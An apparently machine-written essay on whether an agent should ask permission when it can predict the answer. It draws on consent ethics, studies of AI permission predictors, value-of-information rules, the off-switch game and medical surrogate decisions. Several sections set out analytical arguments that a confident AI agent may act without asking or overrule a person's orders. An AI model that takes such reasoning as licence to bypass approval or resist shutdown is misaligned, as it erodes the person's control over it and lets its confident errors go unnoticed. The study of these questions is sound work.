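# Welfare arguments for asking permission when the answer can be predicted

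## Predicting a person's answer and getting their permission

Doctors, relatives, public agencies and software all act on people's behalf, and they can often predict what those people would say if asked. Whether they should ask anyway is an old question in medical ethics, where it comes up over unconscious patients and organ donation. Makers of AI agents, programs that choose their own steps and use other software to carry out a user's task, now face it in practice too.

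Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to book her a flight. The booking tool needs her date of birth and a payment card. The agent has both on file from an earlier trip, estimates that she would agree to share them, and shares them without asking. She would in fact have agreed, so she gets her flight and saves the few seconds a prompt would have taken. It is hard to say what, if anything, she has lost. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses flight booking as an example, and presents a model that makes this sort of estimate from a user's past answers and the answers of similar users.

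### Wanting, agreeing and authorizing

The woman wants an outcome, the flight. She is also disposed to agree, meaning she would say yes if the prompt appeared. Her hypothetical consent is what she would have agreed to under some stated condition, such as knowing exactly what the booking tool does with card numbers. Authorization differs from all three because it is a person's own act of permitting something. The woman did not authorize the transfer of her data, unless she did so by telling the agent to book a flight.

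What a person wants can differ from what they would agree to. A patient can want to get well and still refuse the injection, and a tired customer will agree to terms she does not want. A person who would agree if asked may also mind not being asked. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Someone who correctly predicts that the colleague would say yes, and so borrows the book without asking, has still done something the colleague minds.

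Hypothetical consent differs from a disposition to agree because the stated condition may be very different from being asked now. In another of Enoch's cases, a man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, there is no time to find an interpreter, and a bystander holds him back by force. If asked at that moment, the man would say no, but if he knew about the bridge, he would say yes. A program that estimates his answer would therefore give the opposite result from one that estimates his informed answer, and whoever builds the program has to choose between them. "Predictor" will mean anything that estimates the answer a person would actually give if asked, whether it is a model, a doctor, a relative or an institution.

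Enoch sets out two reasons to doubt that hypothetical consent can replace actual consent. The first is that consenting is the exercise of a power, and a power that nobody exercises has no effect, just as water that would have been there under other conditions does not quench thirst. The second is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. If an unconscious patient would accept a transfusion because she wants to live, then her wanting to live already justifies the transfusion.

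Enoch thinks the second objection fails in some cases. The patient might have agreed because she feared death, obeyed doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor need not know which, only that she would have agreed. So hypothetical consent can matter when the reason for seeking consent is to avoid treating people against their deep commitments. For example, it matters whether the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on principle or someone who merely dreads needles. But hypothetical consent doesn't matter when the point of consent is that the decision belongs to the person. In Enoch's example, a father asks for the salt, and his daughter, worried about his health, will not pass it. What he would have chosen under better conditions is irrelevant.

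He remarks in a footnote that hypothetical consent is not an actual event, so it causes nothing and cannot be useful as a means. People's practice of treating it as if it mattered, however, can be useful or harmful. For anyone who cares only about results, an argument for asking therefore has to point to an effect of asking or of not asking, since the "yes" the woman never gave has no effects.

A person can authorize something without signing a form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* counts a patient who does not protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe as consenting tacitly, since by convention silence there expresses agreement. The term "presumed consent" is ambiguous. It may mean that the person presumably did consent, which is usually false of someone who never filled in a donor card. It may also mean that she presumably would have consented if asked, but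 this is a prediction, so calling it consent is misleading.

A person can also give standing permission, which authorizes a whole kind of action in advance. Wu and colleagues asked 205 participants whether an imagined assistant could share various items of data. For each item, participants chose "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". On average they chose "always" for about 34% of items and "never" for about 11%. For the other items, which were more than half, they decided only for that occasion and wanted to be asked again. A predictor that learns only whether they said yes or no misses that request.

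Other studies of agents also find limits to standing permissions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three arrangements: the user approves every action, a model reviews each action and refers some to the user, or four rules that the user wrote beforehand decide what is allowed. The study scores actions by whether the assigned task required them and whether the person's own policy favours them, two standards that can conflict. The reviewing model gave every participant the same verdicts, so it tracked the task and not the individual's preferences. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and three that did not. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. *Security and Privacy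 in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same authorization may carry different weight from one day to the next, even for a task that looks identical.

### What "accurate" can mean

A predictor's accuracy is the share of its guesses that match what the person would have answered. Wu and colleagues' model scored 85.1% on 7,563 answers from 181 people. Of those answers, 5,244 gave permission, so a program that said "yes" every time would have scored 69%. Without a record of a user's earlier answers, the model scored only 66.9%. The test used only "always" and "never" answers, so the score covers matters on which people were content not to be asked again.

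Calibration is how closely a predictor's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a predictor is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the guesses it makes with 90% confidence are right. A predictor can be accurate but poorly calibrated. If it is as confident in its wrong guesses as in its right ones, its confidence doesn't help in choosing when to ask. Wu and colleagues' model attaches a confidence score to each guess. When they kept only the guesses above a threshold of 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4%, so the scores do help identify correct guesses. However, only 25.9% of requests cleared that threshold, and a result at one threshold gives little evidence of how good the scores are elsewhere on the scale.

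An average also doesn't show which requests the model gets wrong. Of the requests that participants refused, the model would have granted 15.2%, which matters more than the 85.1% to someone worried about leaks. Participants disagreed most about sharing account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers, on which they split almost evenly, and far less about the music they listen to. So the answers of similar people, one of the model's two sources, are probably least useful for the items where a mistake would do the most harm, and Wu and colleagues suggest leaving such items out of the predictions. Accuracy also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. For one person, whose willingness to share varied a great deal from one area of life to another, the model was right 49% of the time, yet a company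 could quote them the overall figure in good faith.

Wu and colleagues could calculate these percentages because they had asked the participants every question. An agent that acts on its guesses without asking collects no answers to check them against, and its user never sees the questions, so neither could calculate such percentages.

A predictor with a perfect score would match the answers people give, including their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. None of them got every permission right by the researchers' standard of what each task required. Reproducing these mistakes may be acceptable if the aim is to do what people would say, but promoting their welfare is a different aim, and arguments for acting on predictions often shift from the first aim to the second.

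### Reasons to ask that depend on welfare

Many people think that bypassing the woman in the flight case wrongs her whatever comes of it. Autonomy, roughly a person's authority over her own life, became the leading justification for informed consent in medicine from the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian accounts hold that autonomy must be respected whether or not it is good for the person who has it. A correct prediction then makes no difference, because the complaint is about who decided. This view may well be right. The question here is what reasons for asking remain if all that counts is how well people's lives go.

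Whether failing to ask makes someone worse off depends on what welfare is. If it is only pleasure and the absence of pain, the colleague whose book is taken for an afternoon and returned without his noticing has lost nothing. If it is getting what one wants, he has lost something even if he never finds out, since he wanted to be asked. Some philosophers also count autonomy itself as part of welfare, which would turn the excluded reason into a welfare reason. Consequentialists are most interested in arguments for asking that work on any of these accounts.

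Consequentialism, in the broad sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, is the view that moral rightness depends only on consequences. It is welfarist when the only consequences that count are gains and losses in individual welfare. It comes in several forms, which can imply different conclusions about the flight.

Act consequentialism evaluates each act separately and counts it as wrong if some available alternative would have produced more good. On this view, all of an act's consequences count, including later effects on trust and habit, so acting without asking can be wrong even when the immediate result is fine.

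The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines full rule consequentialism as the view that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks rules justified by their consequences. If "ask before sharing someone's data" is one of those rules, an agent who shares the data without asking does wrong even when asking would have changed nothing.

The two-level view, which the British philosopher R. M. Hare developed in *Moral Thinking* (1981), separates the standard of right action from the way people should decide. "Critical" thinking selects simple principles by how much good comes of people accepting them, and "intuitive" thinking applies those principles in daily life. Hare separated the two because people are prone to ignorance and self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a principle that allows adultery when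 a marriage is breaking up anyway. This principle might do more good than a simple ban if people followed it exactly, but would-be adulterers who are good at making excuses would abuse it. An institution that decides case by case whether it needs to ask permission could be suspected of making similar excuses.

Hare's view is a form of indirect consequentialism, which holds that people get better results by following rules or dispositions than by calculating the results of each act. Philosophers dispute whether such a view can justify asking permission when the answer is already known.

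Four arguments from welfare favour asking. Asking catches wrong predictions that would otherwise be acted on and go unnoticed. The answers correct the predictor, which becomes less accurate if it receives none. Making decisions maintains people's ability to make them, which they may need if the predictor fails. People who know that an institution asks may also trust it more, and so be more willing to take its advice or give it the information it needs. But asking takes time and attention, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* treats when an agent should stop and ask as an open question.

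### An assistant that takes 1,000 decisions a year

An invented example makes the arguments easier to compare. An assistant makes 1,000 small decisions a year for one person, such as which delivery slot to accept, whether to renew a subscription or which of two trains to book. It predicts her answer correctly 97% of the time, about what Wu and colleagues' model achieved for its best-predicted fifth of users. Answering a question takes her one minute. An ordinary wrong act takes her twenty minutes to notice and correct, roughly the time needed to spot an unwanted booking, cancel it and make another.

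Whether a question is worth the minute it takes depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning the answer before acting. That value is zero if no possible answer would change the act. The 97% figure does not show how well the assistant can tell its doubtful guesses from its safe ones, or whether its mistakes are about train times or something she cares about much more. The twenty-minute loss applies only to mistakes that she notices.

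## The case for acting on the prediction

The strongest case against routine asking still allows many questions. On this view, a predictor should ask when the answer could change its action enough to be worth the trouble, and otherwise act on its prediction. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, takes a similar position: an agent should look for information that will probably change its decision, and defer to a person when a mistake could do more harm than asking. Anyone who cares only about welfare has reason to take this seriously, because a question that could not change anything uses a person's time and attention, which are part of her welfare, without benefiting her.

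### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists have a measure for this, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an AI agent should put a question to its user, and trace it to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Ronald Howard in 1966. In simplified notation, the value of a question is:

VoI = Σ p(y) × V(y) − V(now)

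V(now) is the expected welfare from the best act available on present beliefs. For each possible answer y, p(y) is the probability of hearing it, and V(y) is the expected welfare from whichever act would then be best. The sum of p(y)V(y) over all the answers is the welfare the agent can expect if it asks first. The agent asks only if this sum exceeds V(now) by more than the welfare lost by asking.

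Suppose the assistant from the running example has to book either the 9:10 or the 9:40 train. It is 97% sure that the woman wants the 9:10, and a wrong booking would waste twenty minutes of her time. If it books the 9:10 now, her expected loss is 3% of twenty minutes, or 0.6 minutes. Asking would remove that risk but take a full minute of her time, so the assistant should book the 9:10 without asking.

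Now suppose that the 9:40 is full and she has to travel that morning. The assistant may have no idea whether she prefers the 9:10 or the 9:40, but it will book the 9:10 whatever she says. When one act is best after every possible answer, each V(y) is the value of that act. The average of these values, weighted by the probability of each answer, equals the act's value before asking, so the two terms in the formula cancel and the value of information is zero. Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative, because an agent that hears an answer can still do what it would have done without it.

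A fact can greatly affect the outcome and still not be worth asking about, if knowing it wouldn't change the best decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which an agent has to question an operator who knows facts missing from the records. For each missing fact, a solver calculates the most a planner could lose by not knowing it, whereas Dong and colleagues use the average loss. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so a planner loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

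The value of an answer also depends on what the planner already knows. In one of the routing tasks, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference to a planner who has only the records, but it matters to one who has learned the day's other changes. A planner who estimates the value of each question separately at the start would not ask about the limit.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose only aim is to benefit a person would have reason to let her switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the robot stands for any machine that can either act or submit its plan for approval. The model therefore also applies to permission prompts.

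The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can act at once, tell her what it plans and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and being switched off counts as zero.

| Robot's move | She stops the robot | She lets it go ahead |
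|---|---|---|
| Wait for her decision | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her decision matters only in the top row. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for expected value, and π(U) is the probability that she allows the action when it is worth U to her.

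Suppose a person never makes mistakes, so she allows every action that is good for her and stops every action that is bad for her. By Theorem 1 of the paper, Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad for her. For example, suppose the robot gives a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 9 − 3 = 6 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because she stops the action when it is bad. The gain of 3 is the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is the reasoning behind the value of information, since her decision gives the robot evidence about whether U is positive.

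The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. By Corollary 1, waiting is a best move for a completely certain robot if and only if the person is rational. If the action is certainly worth 10 and she never errs, waiting and acting both yield 10. If there is a 5% chance that she will stop it by mistake, waiting yields 9.5 on average. A predictor that is certain of her preferences therefore gains nothing by waiting, and loses if she may err.

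The tie between asking and acting disappears once there is a penalty for sending messages. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add such a penalty and show that a robot certain of the person's preferences then never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. They conclude that people who value their off switch should not penalise messages. But messages take up busy people's time, so a defender of acting on predictions can use the same result to argue that a predictor sure of the answer should not send them.

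Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant their result as a reason to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. It also supports acting without asking, because in their model waiting is better than acting only when the machine is uncertain. They add in a footnote that a robot could know a person's preferences exactly and still choose something she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks some fact that she has. So asking is pointless only if the agent is certain of the relevant facts as well as her preferences. The agent in the flight example may know that the woman is happy to share her card details but not know that she cancelled the card yesterday.

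### People who answer badly

People also refuse things that would be good for them and approve things that would not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she allows an action is:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to zero she rarely errs, and as β grows her choices become closer to random. In the example with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 30, waiting is still better at β = 5, yielding about 7.9 against 6 for acting. At β = 20 she stops the good action almost four times in ten, so waiting yields only about 5.1 and the robot does better by acting.

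When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait takes a simple form, their Theorem 2:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast her probability of approving rises with the value of the action, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. Waiting is better when the first term is larger.

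They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They consider it irresponsible to offer a child that young a way to stop the car, because the car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler who noticed something wrong could hardly understand it, let alone respond sensibly. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning. The example is convincing because nobody disputes that toddlers' reasoning is limited. But officials who want to skip a question can too easily come to see the adults they serve in the same way.

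Wängberg and colleagues drop the normal distribution and the special formula for errors. They show that the choice depends on only five quantities: the probability that the action is good for her, the average gain if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and her chance of deciding correctly in each case. Acting is better than waiting when the expected loss from her stopping good actions exceeds the expected gain from her stopping bad ones.

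This gives a quick test for inattention. With the same robot, the loss from wrongful refusals is 9 times the rate at which she refuses good actions, and the gain from rightful refusals is 3 times the rate at which she refuses bad ones. If she refuses 5% of requests at random without reading them, the loss is 0.45 and the gain is 0.15, so acting is better even if asking takes her no time or effort. If she approves everything unread, as people who face many prompts often come close to doing, asking changes nothing and takes up her time.

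### One minute against twenty

In the running example, if the assistant asks about all 1,000 decisions, the woman spends 1,000 minutes a year answering. If it never asks, she loses twenty minutes to each of its 30 mistakes, or 600 minutes in total. Never asking therefore saves her 400 minutes a year, nearly seven hours.

The assistant can do better by asking selectively. Asking always takes one minute, while not asking loses, on average, twenty minutes multiplied by the chance of error. These are equal when the chance of error is 5%, so the assistant should ask when the chance is higher than that. In general, the threshold is the loss from asking divided by the loss from a mistake.

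How much time this saves depends on how the mistakes are spread across the decisions. If every decision has a 3% chance of error, none reaches the threshold, and the assistant never asks. But suppose 100 of the decisions are doubtful, with a 20% chance of error each, and the other 900 are nearly safe and produce 10 mistakes in total. The assistant then asks only about the 100, which takes 100 minutes and prevents 20 mistakes. The 10 remaining mistakes waste another 200 minutes. The total is 300 minutes, half the time lost by never asking and less than a third of the time lost by always asking.

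The threshold falls as the stakes rise. If she would lose ten hours to a mistake, the threshold is one in 600, and an assistant that is 99.8% sure of the answer should still ask. In Wu and colleagues' study, the model was right about 70% of the time for the worst-predicted fifth of users. Over 1,000 decisions, that would mean about 300 mistakes and 6,000 minutes of repairs, so those people would be far better off if the assistant asked them every time.

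### Systems that apply the rule

Dong and colleagues' agent makes this calculation with a language model. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then proposes questions, estimates how likely each answer is, and works out how each answer would change the probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

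The agent was tested on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping with details removed from the requests. In one guessing game it had to identify an animal from 100 candidates for a reward of 1, and in another a disease from 15 candidates for a reward of 10. The penalty per question was the same in both, but the agent kept asking questions for longer in the disease game. Across all the tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

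The question-asking agent did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In the combined guessing games, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero, so its questions lost more points than they gained. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the diseases carried the higher stakes.

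*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that asks only if the value of asking exceeds the value of acting now, taking into account that the user may correct a wrong answer later.

On simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. Without those examples, it roughly matched that agent with one eleventh of the questions.

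A second test, on ambiguous factual questions, showed the effect of corrections. With a small language model and a mid-sized word budget, REVOIR averaged about four questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR averaged 1.7 questions and 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. This suits the woman with the assistant, as long as she notices the mistakes.

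Language models played the users in these tests, which matters most for corrections because real people are less forthcoming. Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people act as operators. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. An agent that relies on being corrected later may therefore never get the corrections it needs, and the gains from replacing questions with corrections are probably smaller with real users.

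Language models that don't make an explicit calculation choose their questions poorly. In the same planning tasks, four leading models discovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that did not change it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models given more room to reason generally asked fewer clarifying questions, and that their answers did not reliably improve. So the rule is well supported as a way to choose questions, but an assistant with a capable model does not necessarily follow it.

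### Permission as a record

All of these systems ask questions to get information. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats permission as a separate reason to ask, which can exist even when the agent knows every relevant fact. For example, an agent that knows which of two files the user means may still need permission to delete it permanently. In each of the test's 156 scenarios, the model can act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

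Some of the results support acting without asking. The scenarios in each of twelve pairs differed only in the user's instruction. For example, the user asked the agent either to move a meeting or just to review the calendar for conflicts, and the proposed action was to move the meeting. When the user had not asked for the action, the models' willingness to take it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among the three computer science students who also judged the scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in eight of the twelve cases most of them still thought the agent should go ahead. Three students are a small sample, but their votes suggest that people don't always want to be asked just because they didn't request the action. However, all ten models stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one of them,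 the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

According to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), an agent needs more than a good guess before it acts, but it doesn't always need to ask. A user who tells an agent to cancel "my reservation" implies that she has only one. The agent may act on an assumption like this if it has seen evidence that settles the matter, if the user has answered a question about it or explicitly authorized the action, or if the agent tells her about it while she can still undo the action. If she has two reservations, being 97% sure that she means the earlier one would not be enough on its own, but the agent could cancel that one and promptly tell her about the other.

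*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help without being told to, goes further and removes permission from the calculation. It describes a ledger of which actions a person has authorized, on what, for what purpose and until when. The ledger changes only when she verifiably consents, changes the scope of her consent or withdraws it. The agent may use an estimate of how willing she would be to decide what to offer, but not to change the ledger. A large expected benefit can't outweigh a missing entry, because the agent chooses only among actions that the ledger allows. If it doesn't know whether it has permission for an outside action, it can't take that action, but it can ask.

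Under this scheme, the agent in the flight example may not send the woman's card details based on a prediction, however accurate, without a ledger entry that covers them. Her "yes" is then valuable even if the agent was sure of it, because it permits another action. The value of information is positive after all, but only because the agent needed the entry and could not act until she answered.

A welfarist can object that this assumes what needs proving. If the assistant would have done the same thing with her approval as without it, the ledger has used a minute of her time, and its defender has to explain how that benefited her or anyone else. The objection is weaker where she can give standing permission. One answer might cover a year of train bookings, and the assistant could then use its predictions freely within that limit. For most of the 1,000 decisions, the ledger and the 5% rule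 may differ by only a few minutes of her time a year. They still conflict when no entry covers an action but the assistant is nearly certain she would approve it.

### Two assumptions behind the calculation

The case for acting on the prediction assumes that the predictor knows how likely it is to be wrong. The 5% rule uses the assistant's own estimate of its chance of error. If it estimates 2% for some kind of decision when the truth is 10%, it will act every time, and its errors will waste an average of two minutes per decision when asking would have taken one. The calculation will still appear to favour acting because it uses the mistaken estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent which is overconfident in its evaluations will be difficult to correct, and that an underconfident one will be ineffective. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned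 a person's tastes from 30 of her choices. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred to her, while a robot that used only its single best estimate never did, however little evidence it had.

The calculation also assumes that a question has no effect beyond its answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that information never has negative value, and state that this holds for questions that change neither the possible actions nor the value of each one. Tang, Cao and colleagues allow that a question may also matter as a courtesy, as a commitment or for the relationship between the two parties, even when its answer has no value as information. The off-switch game leaves out these effects. Its payoff table gives the action the same value to the person, U, whether she allowed it or the robot went ahead without asking. It therefore can't represent a colleague who would gladly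 lend his book but would resent someone taking it without asking.

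## Asking as protection against errors nobody notices

A predictor that asks only when it is unsure will not ask when it is sure and wrong, and the robot in the off-switch game has the same weakness. Only a requirement to ask regardless of confidence covers these cases, and it has to come from outside the predictor, through a law, a company's policy or an instruction from the person herself.

The case for an outside requirement to ask rests mainly on undetected errors, wrong predictions that the predictor acts on and that neither it nor the person notices. If confident mistakes always came to light, the person could correct them and stop relying on the predictor for that kind of decision.

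### Fifty invitations

So far, the assistant in the running example has made 30 mistakes a year, each wasting twenty minutes. Now suppose that 50 of its 1,000 decisions are about invitations to work events. The woman has turned down almost all such invitations before, so the assistant declines them and reports 99.9% confidence that she would too. It is wrong about five of them, including one to an event an old friend was going to. She never sees the invitations, so she never finds out. Suppose missing each of those five events is as bad for her as losing 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. The other 25 mistakes still waste twenty minutes each.

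| What the assistant does | Minutes spent answering | Minutes lost to ordinary mistakes | Minutes lost to missed events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Always asks | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Asks about these invitations only | 50 | 500 | 0 | 550 |

The assistant is still right 97% of the time, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Its rule for deciding when to ask doesn't help either, even if it knows exactly how much a missed event matters to her. The assistant multiplies its estimated 0.1% chance of error by 500 minutes, gets half a minute, and concludes that a one-minute question isn't worth asking. The true chance of error is 10%, so she loses an average of 50 minutes each time it declines an invitation without asking.

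Whoever requires the assistant to ask does not have to know about the 10%. Asking about an invitation is worth a minute if the chance of error is above one in 500. The assistant reports one in 1,000, so doubting that this figure is accurate to within a factor of two is enough to justify asking. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 1,500 guesses without a mistake to be 95% sure that the error rate is below one in 500. At 50 invitations a year, that would take thirty years.

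Requiring the assistant to ask would also do little harm here if it turned out to be unnecessary. Asking about all 50 invitations would waste a net 25 minutes a year if the assistant's confidence were justified, but would save 2,450 minutes if the true error rate were 10%.

### How predictors come to be confident and wrong

A predictor that has mostly seen common answers can do well on average while missing nearly everyone who wants something else. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients chose treatments for hypothetical strokes, and their surrogates (the people who would decide on their behalf) predicted their choices. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates predicted only one of those refusals. Someone who assumed that everybody wanted the drug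 would have been right 97.5% of the time. When the alternative to the drug was a procedure to remove the clot, 19 patients wanted the procedure, and the surrogates identified two of them. Patients like these have the most to gain from being asked.

A model may also have no way to represent what a person wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives orders from a person and either follows them or does what it infers she really wants. The value of an action to her is a weighted sum of its features:

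R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + … + θₙφₙ(a)

Each φ is a feature of the action, such as a train's price or speed, and each θ is the weight she gives that feature. She knows the weights, while the robot estimates them from her orders, allowing for her occasional mistakes. The robot's advantage is the average value of what it does minus the average value of what she ordered. By Theorem 1 of the paper, the advantage is never negative if the robot has a correct model and makes the best use of her orders. If she is also not perfectly rational, the advantage is eventually positive.

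This result favours acting on predictions, but it depends on the model including everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model had too few features, it overruled the person more often than it should have, and could leave her worse off than if it had simply obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually reached the maximum advantage over a robot that always obeys.

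Missing features have this effect because they can make a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose the woman can choose between a cheap, fast train, an expensive, slow one, and one that is middling in both respects, and she orders the middling one. If the robot's model contains only price and speed, no set of weights makes that train her single best choice, because one of the other two always does at least as well. The robot therefore treats her order as a slip and books the cheap, fast train. She ordered the middling train because she uses a wheelchair and it is the only one with level boarding. More orders would give the robot a better estimate of how much she cares about price and speed, but no information about wheelchairs. The assistant that declines invitations would have the same defect if its model recorded that an event was work-related but not who else was going.

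Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect the problem. If a robot's model has the right features, fitting it to the first order alone will almost always lead the robot to choose the action ordered. So the robot obeys for the first ten rounds and counts how often a model fitted to each order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If the count is low, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. However, it requires the person's orders, so a predictor that never consults her can't use it.

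Some errors occur because only the person knows the relevant facts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose training a language model on a patient's own emails, posts and health records to estimate what she would choose if she became unable to decide. They call it a "digital psychological twin". *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that writing text like hers is a different task from predicting her medical choices. The model's output is more likely to be accurate when her records contain something relevant to the decision, such as earlier remarks about treatment or risk. If she changed her mind after watching her father die and never wrote about it, the model will still produce a fluent answer, but one that doesn't account for the change.

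When many people use the same predictor, they can share its errors. A daughter who misjudges her father's wishes affects one patient, but a faulty program can misjudge thousands of people in the same direction. Wu and colleagues' data-sharing model takes recommendations from the answers of similar users and uses only those with high confidence. These recommendations were right 89.5% of the time for the worst-predicted fifth of users and 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted fifth. When a recommendation was wrong, the model still tended to follow it. Users may find such mistakes hard to spot, because a friend's assistant is likely to have done the same thing.

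### How often predictions are right

Medicine has the longest record of testing predictions, because doctors often have to treat patients who can't say what they want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies. Each study asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked surrogates to predict the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference.

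Studies disagree about whether discussion improves accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one that linked it to a 29% increase. The same review includes a study of 60 pairs in which accuracy averaged 63% but ranged from 17% in one scenario to 97% in another.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment only if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. But the rule gives the same answer for every patient in the same condition, so it is always wrong about those who want something else. In a national survey of 1,311 US adults, 75% said they would not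 want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that answer for everyone, including anyone in the remaining quarter who would want to be kept alive.

Surrogates' confidence is a weak guide to their accuracy. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over whose partners had answered the same questionnaire about the end of life. More than 80% said they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share of exactly right answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. People who said they knew their partner's wishes about treatment very well got about half a question more right, out of three, than those who said they knew little. But when asked how much it mattered to their partner to choose where to die, 42% of the confident respondents were wrong, almost exactly the same share as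 among all respondents.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, slightly more often than the participants' partners. In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample, 63% of people wanted resuscitation, so a program that always predicted "yes" would probably have been only a little less accurate than the model.

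The results for language models are less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving language models examples of a person's moral choices hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy, so the examples did contain information useful for prediction.

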